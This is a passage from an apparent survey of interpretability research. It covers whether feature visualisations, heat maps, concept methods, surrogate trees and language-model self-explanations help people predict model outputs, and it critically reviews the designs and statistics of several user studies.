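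The two photographs in each trial also came from opposite extremes of activation, because the researchers wanted participants to do as well as possible. A participant could succeed by noticing that only one picture had stripes. They did not need to know how much the activation would fall if the stripes were fainter, or how much striping the network needed to give a particular label.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

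Synthetic images might still be better for separating features that occur together in photographs. A dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so photographs may not show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by asking people to predict the effect of covering part of a picture.

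Researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covered. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose which copy activated the unit more strongly. Each participant did this 18 times, with one of four kinds of reference images or with none.

The analysis covered 250 people recruited online, 50 in each group. Those without references were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 67%, but photographs, a mixture of the two, and partly blurred photographs all gave between 66% and 67%. The two lead researchers did only slightly better than the participants when they took the test, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

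The blurred photographs are especially relevant to Mann's theory. Only the patch that mattered most to the unit stayed sharp, which is a form of stage setting, but these photographs helped people no more than ordinary ones did. Neither leaving out inert features nor pointing to the relevant region gave participants a clear advantage.

People could also have been right about 63% of the time without learning anything about the unit, by always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object. The references improved on this strategy by only about four points. The covered squares were all the same size, so they may have hidden several features at once. A test that removed only the dog's eyes might show a larger benefit from synthetic images.

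### Larger networks and less extreme pictures

Inception V1 is a small network from the mid-2010s, and larger networks might have units that are easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by having people make the same choice between two photographs for units from nine networks. These ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people took part.

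Accuracy was around 80% for every network when photographs were the references. Neither larger networks nor more training data improved it, and the newest designs did slightly worse than Inception V1. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs. They helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary version, but photographs still helped much more.

Accuracy depended much more on how extreme the test photographs were. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the unit more strongly than about 99% of the collection does. Accuracy fell sharply when the explanations were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Units that had been easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder one.

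One possible explanation is that a unit responds to one feature in its most extreme images and to another in the rest. The researchers argue against this because the activations taper off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes a sudden change of feature less likely, but several features that overlap in strength could also produce a smooth curve.

The result is a serious problem for using extreme images to predict ordinary behaviour, because nearly all the inputs a network receives are less extreme than those in the harder test. People's 92% accuracy on the most extreme photographs is therefore a poor guide to how well they could predict a unit's response to a typical one. These networks date from 2022 or earlier, so newer ones could differ.

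### What the highest activation leaves open

Feature visualisation can also mislead people if the network processes synthetic images differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They generated images for units in the last layer of Inception V1, where each unit corresponds to a class, and compared the activations these images caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the same class.

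They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0, meaning that an image generated for "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

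Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This gives reason to doubt that it helps people forecast a network's behaviour. If a synthetic robin gets its high score from patterns that seldom occur in photographs, a viewer who learns those patterns will not know what to look for in a new photograph. Visualisation could still be useful for forecasting, because a synthetic image could show the feature that matters even if the network processes it differently from a photograph in most layers. Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone who can alter a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing how it processes ordinary pictures.

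Even a perfect visualisation shows only what activates a unit most, so it leaves much of the unit's behaviour unknown. Suppose a person knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. For any other image, they can guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of using this information guarantees a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

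The watermark classifier's score is 2b + 3w, but a different classifier could use 5bw, which is zero unless both cues are present.

| Picture | 2b + 3w | 5bw |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 0 | 0 |
| Breast only | 2 | 0 |
| Watermark only | 3 | 0 |
| Both cues | 5 | 5 |

Both functions reach the same highest and lowest values on the same pictures. A picture with only the watermark gets a value nearer the highest on the first function and the lowest value on the second. Someone who had seen only the pictures with the highest and lowest values could not tell which function the classifier used.

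The proof is about what a person can be certain of in every case. Participants in the experiments did better than chance, so real units are evidently easier to predict than the worst possible ones. But photographs with the highest activations have the same limitation, since they also come from the top of the range. Showing some pictures from the middle, such as a watermarked blackbird that scores 3, would probably help.

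### Grouping saliency maps

Explanations of ordinary predictions can supply some of what extreme images leave out, if there are enough explanations and someone can see the pattern in them. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search for patterns with a method called spectral relevance analysis. It makes a heat map for every picture in a class and reduces the maps to the same small size. It then links each map to the ones most like it and looks for groups with many links inside them and few to other maps.

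By grouping the maps, researchers discovered that a horse classifier had four strategies, two of which relied on a source tag. They only had to look at a few pictures from each group and work out what the marked regions had in common, so nobody needed to suspect the tag beforehand. This is easier than interpreting a single map, because a group of maps that mark lettering on different backgrounds makes it fairly clear that the lettering matters.

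The sizes of the groups also indicate how often the classifier uses each strategy, but they do not show how the strategies combine. If a picture contains both a tag and a rider, a viewer cannot tell from the groups alone whether removing the tag would change the label. The researchers had to test this by altering pictures.

The method works best when a shortcut appears in the same place each time, because it compares the layout of the maps. Maps for pictures with the source tag formed separate groups for portrait and landscape, probably because converting the maps to the same shape put the tag in a different position for each orientation. A watermark whose position varied from picture to picture might produce maps too different to form a group.

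### Testing a concept chosen in advance

Someone who already has a feature in mind can test directly whether the model responds to it. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how sensitive a model's prediction of a class such as "zebra" is to a concept such as "striped".

The user collects pictures that show the concept and random pictures for comparison. TCAV records the activations that both sets cause in one layer of the network, then fits a linear boundary between them. The concept vector v is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the pictures with the concept. For an image x, let h(x) be the layer's activations and s the score for the class. The sensitivity to the concept is

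S(x) = ∇s(h(x)) · v

which is positive if a small step towards the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class for which S(x) is positive. If stripes would raise the score for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. Researchers repeat the procedure with other random pictures to check that the result is not due to chance.

TCAV names the feature and covers a whole class, so a viewer does not have to guess the feature or whether it matters across the class. But the TCAV score is only the fraction of pictures with a positive sensitivity to the feature, however small that sensitivity is. Suppose one layer of the watermark classifier records the two cues directly. A step towards the watermark would raise the "robin" score for every picture, so the TCAV score for watermarks would be 1. A feature that added only a hundredth of a point to the "robin"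 score would also have a TCAV score of 1. A person could therefore learn that watermarks count in favour of "robin" without learning that a watermark is enough to produce the label.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) also note that sensitivity measures cannot show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for an output, which someone predicting that output needs to know.

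### Surrogate decision trees

A surrogate model, such as a short decision tree, gives conditions for an output. To make one, a developer runs the original model on many inputs and trains the tree to reproduce its outputs instead of the true labels. At each branch, the training algorithm chooses the question that best separates inputs with different outputs. The tree's fidelity is the share of new inputs on which the tree gives the same output as the original model.

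If the tree is short and its questions are about features people can observe, a person can apply it to a new input by hand, without the original model or an explanation of that input. This is a considerable advantage over methods such as CoBoT, which has to run the model before selecting the right rule.

A tree can agree closely with a classifier and still miss its shortcut. For the 1,000 bird photographs, a tree with the single question "Is an orange-red breast visible?" agrees with the watermark classifier 99.6% of the time. Asking about the watermark whenever the answer is no would remove the four errors. But developers often require each branch to contain a minimum number of examples, so that the tree does not fit accidents in the data. If the minimum is five, the training algorithm will not add the second question, because one of its branches would contain only four photographs, and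 the tree will be wrong about every watermarked blackbird.

The developer could avoid this by pasting the watermark onto half the photographs before fitting the tree, but only if they already suspected the watermark or routinely tested many possible shortcuts.

A decision tree also needs suitable features to test. A table of loan applications already has columns such as income and savings, but a photograph has only pixels, so somebody must first choose the features and find a way to detect them in each picture.

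### Sets of concepts that keep or change a label

Canizales and colleagues' own method combines named concepts with conditions for an output. The concepts come from a list of 150 to 300 words. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, converts each word into a direction in its internal representation of images. Linear formulas translate between this representation and the studied classifier's, so users need not collect pictures of each concept.

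The method then erases concepts from the representation of a picture and checks the label. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the label when the method erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the label. Neither set may contain unnecessary concepts. For one group of ship pictures, for example, the concept "harbour" alone was enough to keep the label "ship".

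Canizales and colleagues compute these sets for many pictures that the model treats in the same way, such as deer that it labels correctly or trucks that it mistakes for something else. They count how often each set occurs. If the word list included the robin's breast and the watermark, and the erasure worked perfectly, the 184 pictures that the watermark classifier labels "robin" would give these counts:

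| Concepts | Pictures where they are enough to keep the label | Pictures where erasing them removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 180 | 144 |
| Watermark | 40 | 4 |
| Breast and watermark together | 0 | 36 |

The last row has a zero because either concept alone is enough, so the pair is not needed. A person who understood this table would know that each cue can produce the label and how common each one is. None of the other methods shows both so directly.

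A real model with 300 concepts has far too many sets of concepts to check, so the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original label. They report evidence for this in their classifiers, but the assumption would fail for a model in which one concept can reverse the effect of another.

To find out whether the explanations apply beyond the pictures that produced them, Canizales and colleagues randomly divided the pictures for each behaviour into two separate subsets. Let A and B be the K most frequent explanations in each subset. Their measure of generalisability is

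Gen@K = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. With K = 5, two lists that share four explanations score 4/6, or about 0.67. The researchers tried values of K from 1 to 5 and found that the most frequent explanations were stable in most cases. For most of the behaviours they examined, ten or fewer explanations covered every picture. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more pictures than longer ones.

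This is evidence that the explanations are not due to chance in a particular sample, but it does not measure how well anyone could predict a label. Both subsets contain only pictures that the model treated in the same way. "Harbour" could be among the most frequent explanations for "ship" in both, even if the model gave other labels to most pictures of harbours. To predict the label of a new harbour picture, a person would also need to know how the model treats harbours without ships.

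The researchers partly address this by mixing pictures from several behaviours. Individual explanations then applied to a much smaller share of the pictures, which suggests they are fairly specific to the behaviour they came from. However, no participants tried to use the explanations, and some would be hard to use. When one model correctly labelled satellite pictures "annual crop", the five explanations that covered the most pictures included "fairy" and "coal". The model may respond to something real that happens to lie in the same direction as those words, but a person wouldn't know from them what to look for in a new satellite picture.

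## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict unseen outputs

Canizales and colleagues' stability scores do not show whether people could use their explanations to predict a label. Several groups have studied such questions with simulation tests on tables, text and photographs. Their results differ widely, partly because a poorly designed test can show a large gain even if people have learned nothing about the model.

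### What a fair test needs

Hase and Bansal combined four controls: separate inputs for explaining and testing, a baseline showing the same examples without explanations, equal numbers of correct and wrong model outputs, and a requirement that people answer every item. The table shows how leaving out one control at a time could change the results of an invented test with 100 inputs and two possible labels.

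| Missing control | Apparent change in accuracy | Change with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test inputs | 50% to 100% | 50% to 50% |
| Baseline with the same examples | 50% to 67% | 65% to 67% |
| Equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs | 74% to 86% | 50% to 50% |
| An answer on every item | 50% to 100% | 50% to 55% |

In the first row, people see explanations of the same inputs they are tested on. If those explanations include the answers, as LIME's do by showing predicted probabilities, people can score 100% by copying. Hase and Bansal list three studies from 2018 and 2019 that used the same inputs for explaining and testing.

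People also learn from examples without explanations. In the second row, seeing some inputs with the model's outputs raises accuracy from 50% to 65%, and adding explanations raises it to 67%. Researchers who compared only the final score with guessing would attribute the whole 17-point gain to the explanations.

In the third row, the classifier labels 90% of the test photographs correctly. Participants recognise the bird in 80% of them and always expect the classifier to agree with them. Their predictions are correct when they and the classifier are both right or both wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Suppose that heat maps outline the bird in the test photographs, so that participants recognise it in 95% of them. Their score rises to 86%, although they have learned only about the photographs. If the classifier mislabelled half of the test photographs, their score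 would be 50% with or without the maps.

In the last row, the explanation applies to ten of the 100 inputs. Participants answer those ten correctly and decline to answer the rest, so all their answers are right. If they had to guess the other 90, they would get about 45 of them right and score 55% overall.

Someone who knows that an explanation does not apply to an input has understood its scope, but forcing them to guess hides this. Researchers could record both people's predictions and whether they think the explanation applies by asking for an answer and a confidence rating on every item.

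### The Anchors user study

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced Anchors, they tested it on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted the outputs of two models, one that predicted personal income and one that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. For each model, they looked at ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation and later a second. At each stage they predicted the outputs for ten randomly chosen test inputs. Each student saw anchors for one model and LIME explanations for the other.

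Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to predict only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". They reported the share of inputs that students answered and the precision of those answers. The table also gives a rough estimate of what the students would have scored if they had tossed a coin for every unanswered input.

| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: precision | Income: with guesses | Rearrest: answered | Rearrest: precision | Rearrest: with guesses |
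|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 54% | 63.5% | 83.1% | 71% |
| One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 66% | 55.4% | 98.1% | 77% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 72% | 24.6% | 97.8% | 62% |
| Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 81% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 64% |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 73% | 45.4% | 95.8% | 71% |

Students who saw anchors answered with high precision in almost every case, as Ribeiro and colleagues had hoped, but they answered fewer questions. In the estimates that count unanswered questions as coin-flip guesses, two anchors do worse than two LIME explanations on the income model and no better than no explanation on the rearrest model. Students would probably guess better than a coin, so these estimates can't show that anchors failed, but they do show that the reported precision doesn't establish how much students learned about the model as a whole.

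The study also chose its test inputs at random, so students could do well by predicting the true answer when the model was usually right. It had no comparison group that went through the same stages without explanations, so practice could account for some of the improvement after the first stage.

Practice is unlikely to explain the difference between anchors and LIME, because the students had equal practice with both. On the income data, they took 13 seconds per prediction with one anchor and 28.5 seconds with one LIME explanation. In another task, students predicted how a model would answer questions about two pictures. Their precision with anchors was 93.0% for the first picture and 98.9% for the second, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. For the first picture, precision was slightly lower with LIME than with no explanation. The anchors seem to have helped students recognise which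 inputs an explanation covered.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal were the first to use all four controls together. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and ten came back for a second test with different data and a different method. After excluding a few participants, they had 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The tests used film reviews and the income data, and about half the responses came from forward tests and half from counterfactual tests.

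Each test used one of five explanation methods: LIME, Anchors, a decision boundary method, a prototype method, or a composite of those four. The decision boundary method showed, step by step, the edits that would flip the model's output. The prototype method showed the most similar case from a stored set, with scores for the features that made it similar.

The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy after people saw explanations, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. Each response counts twice, once under its kind of data and once under its kind of test.

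| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

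Only two of these intervals exclude zero. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 percentage points (p = 0.014), and prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (p = 0.032). Without explanations, people's average accuracy was about 71% on tabular data and 63% in counterfactual tests.

Hase and Bansal call these two improvements clear, which is too strong. The table contains 20 comparisons, and if no method had any effect, about one would still pass the usual threshold by chance. A strict correction for just the ten comparisons by kind of data would require p below 0.005.

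The other 18 results are not evidence that the explanations were useless. Most of the intervals extend about nine points either way, and at that width a true five-point gain in accuracy would reach significance only about one time in five. Some combinations of method and data had only three or four participants. The saliency maps in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study of cats and horses raised accuracy by 5.6 points, a gain that Hase and Bansal's tests would probably have missed.

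Another complication with the prototype result is that people in that group were predicting the outputs of a different model. The prototype method is itself a classifier, which labels an input by finding the most similar stored case. The group's improvement suggests that a model built to work this way may be easier to predict, but adding prototypes to an existing model might not have the same effect.

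Memory may also explain why prototypes seemed to help in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. Some participants in the forward test said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples, while those in the counterfactual test had the explanation and the original input in front of them.

Two of the edited reviews show how people could use an explanation. One originally read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model rated it positive. The edit changed "sucks" to "bothers" and kept "funny". LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one, so a reader could infer that the rating would stay positive. Among people who saw LIME or prototype explanations, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

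The other was the "bittersweet" review, whose rating changed to negative when Hase and Bansal replaced three of its words. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after explanations. The anchor for the original review was the single word "bittersweet", which the edit removed, so the anchor no longer applied. LIME's explanation included all three replaced words but gave each a weight below 0.04, so it did not suggest that changing them would reverse the rating.

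### Ratings and usefulness

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had given its output. If explanations with higher ratings also led to better predictions, developers could collect ratings instead of running simulation tests.

The ratings were a poor guide to how much an explanation improved accuracy. On tabular data, the composite explanations averaged a rating of 5.10, the second highest of the five methods, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual tests on text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 points. The range for tabular data was almost the same. Hase and Bansal point out that this does not rule out a relationship, but any relationship seems too weak for ratings to replace a test.

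People may revise such judgements when they learn how well they did. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked participants to rate their understanding of an explanation method before a task, after it, and again after seeing their score. The average rating was 3.8 out of 5 after the task, then fell to 3.5 after participants saw their score. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse.

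### Finding the right label among four explanations

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies of 50 people each to compare heat maps with prototypes. In the main task, participants saw a photograph with four explanations, each for a different label, and chose the explanation for the correct label. Participants who saw heat maps also chose the label they thought the model had predicted. The researchers hid the names of the labels, and many photographs showed bird species that most people cannot tell apart, so participants could not succeed by naming the bird.

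The methods were GradCAM, which makes heat maps for existing networks, and three classifiers designed to be interpretable. BagNet scores small patches of a photograph and adds up the scores. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the photograph with prototype patches from the training pictures, and ProtoTree arranges its comparisons in a decision tree. These are the results for the bird photographs, where guessing would be right 25% of the time:

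| Task | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the correct label when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Find the correct label when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Find the model's label when it was right | 69.2% | 50.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Find the model's label when it was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | not tested | not tested |

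This task is easier than forecasting an unseen output, because people had explanations of the photograph they were judging. The low scores for BagNet are therefore surprising. BagNet always predicts the label whose heat map has the highest total, so participants only had to pick the map with the most red and the least blue. They did so about half the time when the model was right, and barely more often than chance when it was wrong. The maps for the leading labels apparently looked too similar to tell apart.

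In another task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought it was correct. With GradCAM explanations, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and it resembles the belief projection that Yang and colleagues found. Someone who believes nearly every prediction with an explanation will be bad at forecasting a model's mistakes.

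The prototype classifiers had a different problem. To apply a ProtoTree explanation to a new photograph, a person has to judge whether the photograph contains a given prototype. But when participants rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the photograph that the model had matched it with, their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores. The participants did understand decision trees, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly.

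*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* did not show the prototypes as the models use them. Participants saw prototypes sorted by label, without activation values, and had to give fine-grained ratings of a vague quality, which people do unreliably. This could have lowered the correlation, so the 0.06 figure is uncertain. The objection does not affect the results for heat maps.

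### Training people on heat maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues set a task closer to real forecasting in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Their 1,150 participants studied photographs with a classifier's labels and heat maps, then predicted its labels for new photographs without heat maps. For comparison, some people trained without heat maps, and others trained with maps that contained no information about the classifier, to test whether merely having something extra to look at helped.

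The experiments used three classifiers. One distinguished huskies from wolves and relied on the background. Another sorted leaves, a task that untrained people find very hard. The third was an ImageNet classifier, where the aim was to understand when it went wrong. Several kinds of heat map helped people predict the classifiers' labels for the dogs and the leaves, but none reliably helped with ImageNet.

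The result for huskies and wolves supports the earlier LIME experiment with snow. The newer experiment added a control group and new photographs, and heat maps still helped people notice that a classifier was relying on the background.

Colin and colleagues considered whether the maps failed on ImageNet because they were unfaithful, but standard automatic measures of faithfulness did not predict which maps people would find useful. They suggest, as Mann also argues, that heat maps show people which part of an image a classifier uses but not what it detects there. This matters less when the classifier relies on a snowy background than when it distinguishes two similar animals and the map highlights the face of each.

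They also criticise Hase and Bansal for giving every participant the explanations in the second round. By then participants had already made one set of predictions, and in the forward test they saw the same examples again. Any improvement could come partly from practice, and tiredness could hide a real gain. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires more participants, because people differ in ability.

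### Later tests with fewer controls

Some later researchers did not use Hase and Bansal's controls, and some report much larger effects. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, built a language classifier that explains its output by showing similar training examples. They asked people to replicate its outputs on 50 sentences from each of two datasets, and three people judged each sentence.

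| Explanation | Sentiment of sentences | Whether a text answers a question |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen examples | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Most similar examples | 90.0% | 92.0% |

The difference of more than 40 points between random and similar examples is less impressive than it looks, because people saw explanations of the sentences they were judging. The classifiers were also right about 95% of the time or more, so anyone who could tell whether a sentence was positive would nearly always match the output. Each of Xie and colleagues' datasets had only two labels, so people who saw random examples did slightly worse than chance. The random examples probably misled them, which makes the other explanations look better than they would if compared with no explanation.

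*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a similar test with 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified the texts themselves, then saw an explanation of each text and predicted the model's output. The researchers chose texts on which every method was between 80% and 90% accurate, so a participant who always gave the true label would have scored 80% to 90% without learning anything about the model.

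### Language models in place of people

Some researchers have replaced human participants with language models, which makes it easier to run much larger tests. *ConSim* (2025) divides the test into stages. The predictor first receives a description of the task and possibly a global explanation, such as a list of the concepts that matter for each label. It then receives example outputs from the model being explained, with or without local explanations, and predicts that model's outputs for new inputs. This lets researchers compare a global explanation alone with a global explanation plus local ones.

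Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated and extended these tests. They balanced the test inputs so that the model being predicted was right on half of them, which meant a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. But a language model given only the task and the names of the labels scored over 70% on several datasets. To score that high, it must have predicted at least 40% of the other model's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both models to classify.

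This limitation of balancing could also affect people. If an ambiguous photograph misleads both the classifier and the participant, they will agree on the wrong label. Researchers therefore still need a baseline without explanations, even when they use equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs.

Explanations added little to these scores, whether the language model received global explanations alone or local ones as well. The gains were clearest for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the average score was 71.2% whether the explanation method associated "dentist" with relevant words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" or irrelevant ones such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Poché and colleagues think the language models mostly ignored the explanations and did the classification task themselves.

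Hiding the label names did not solve the problem. When the researchers replaced them with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, the best explanation simply associated "Class_0" with "surgeon". The predictor could learn from it what the codes stood for, but nothing about how the classifier worked.

These results come from language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, so more capable models might make better use of explanations. They are also weak evidence about people, who have different prior knowledge and worse memories. Other automated tests have the same flaws as earlier studies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first model's outputs, but also provides explanations for the unseen inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses Hase and Bansal's before-and-after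 design.

### Why the results are mixed

Some of the failures probably happened because the explanations were unfaithful. For example, LIME's tiny weights for the "bittersweet" review did not reflect how much the three words mattered together. But people also often failed to identify the output of BagNet, and unfaithfulness cannot explain that, because BagNet's heat maps add up to exactly the scores that decide the label. Colin and colleagues also found no connection between faithfulness and usefulness in their experiments, which suggests that making heat maps more faithful would not be enough.

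The Anchors study is the best evidence that leaving an explanation's scope unstated causes mistakes. After one LIME explanation of the income model, students answered 89% of the questions and got nearly a third of those answers wrong. After one anchor, they answered 43% and got all of them right. However, Hase and Bansal found no clear benefit from anchors when people had to answer every question. Stating the scope seems to prevent people from applying an explanation too widely, but it can't help them with inputs the explanation doesn't cover.

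Several results fit the idea that people cannot recognise the relevant features in new inputs. LIME's one clear success in Hase and Bansal's experiment was on tabular data, where every feature has a name and a fixed column. Heat maps helped when the relevant feature was a snowy background, but not when it was an unknown detail of an ImageNet photograph. People's judgements of similarity also differed from ProtoTree's similarity scores. None of these studies varied only how recognisable the feature was, so other differences between the tasks could explain the results.

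Small samples are enough to explain many of Hase and Bansal's unclear results. They are less likely to explain the failure on ImageNet, because Colin and colleagues used the same approach to detect gains with two other classifiers.

A classifier with a known rule would make it easier to separate these causes. Researchers could write explanations of something like the watermark classifier that were certain to be faithful, then give one group a marked region, another the feature's name, and a third both its name and scope. They would need about 1,470 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 65% between two groups, and more if each person answered many questions. Hase and Bansal collected between 179 and 320 answers for each method and kind of data.

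## Language models' explanations of their own answers

In the experiment just described, researchers would have to write out the feature's name and scope themselves. A language model can supply both in ordinary sentences when asked why it gave an answer. These self-explanations can state general rules, but the model may not follow them.

### What a sentence can state

Suppose someone asks a language model whether eagles can fly, and it answers yes. An attribution method might give high scores to the words "eagles" and "fly", but a reader could not tell from those scores what the model would answer about sparrows, penguins or bats. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues imagine the model explaining its answer by saying that all birds can fly. Anyone who knows that penguins are birds would then expect the model to answer that penguins can fly.

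The explanation is false about birds, but it could still explain the model well. If the model does answer that penguins can fly, the reader has learned a rule that predicts the model's behaviour.

The sentence works this way because it names a feature, being a bird, and the word "all" specifies which cases the rule covers. A heat map has no equivalent of "all", "unless" or "either". One short sentence can express the watermark classifier's either-or rule, which takes several pictures to illustrate.

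A language model's explanation of its own answer is not guaranteed to be true of the model. LIME's weights at least reflect some of the model's outputs, but a language model generates an explanation as it generates any other text. The explanation may sound sensible and still be a poor guide to the model's other answers.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork for religious reasons. The explanation is accurate about Morocco, but it would mislead a reader into expecting the same answer about pork belly, which GPT-4 said is not hard to find there.

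### Generality and precision

To measure how far an explanation reaches and how often it is right, Chen and colleagues have language models write new questions that the explanation seems to settle. They discard any question whose answer a reader can't infer from the explanation. Let C be the set of questions that remain, h(x′) the answer a reader infers for question x′, and f(x′) the model's actual answer. Simulation precision is the share of questions on which the two agree:

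precision = P(h(x′) = f(x′) | x′ ∈ C)

Simulation generality is one minus the average similarity α between two different questions in C:

generality = 1 − mean α(x′, x″)

One way to calculate α is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number that appear in either, ignoring common words such as "can". Suppose C contains "Can penguins fly?", "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?". Each pair shares one word out of three, so the generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the model answers yes only for sparrows, the precision of the explanation "all birds can fly" is 1/3.

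Precision resembles the validity of an ExSum rule. Generality measures how varied the questions are, so it differs from coverage, which is the share of inputs the explanation applies to. Rewording a question, for example to "Could an ostrich cross a river by air?", could raise generality without making the explanation apply to more inputs.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues applied these measures to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the models answered yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. In the other, they chose the better of two replies to a user's post. The models explained their answers either through a chain of thought, written before the answer, or through a post-hoc explanation, written after it. The table gives the explanations' precision.

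| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, but writing the reasoning before the answer made no clear difference. People predicted the models' answers to the yes-or-no questions, while GPT-4 predicted which replies the models would choose. In two of the results, GPT-4 was therefore predicting its own answers, which may have made the task easier.

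A precision of about 80% is also less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would be right half the time and nobody, for comparison, predicted answers without seeing explanations. Readers could infer an answer to only about 59% of the yes-or-no questions, even though the language models had written the questions to suit the explanations.

People's ratings of the explanations for factual accuracy and logic were almost unrelated to how precise the explanations were. The correlation was about 0.02, compared with about 0.38 between different people's ratings. Chen and colleagues infer that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict.

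### Adding a baseline

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the simulatability gain by the largest gain that was possible and call the result the normalised simulatability gain (NSG). If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. This was a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG was 34.7%.

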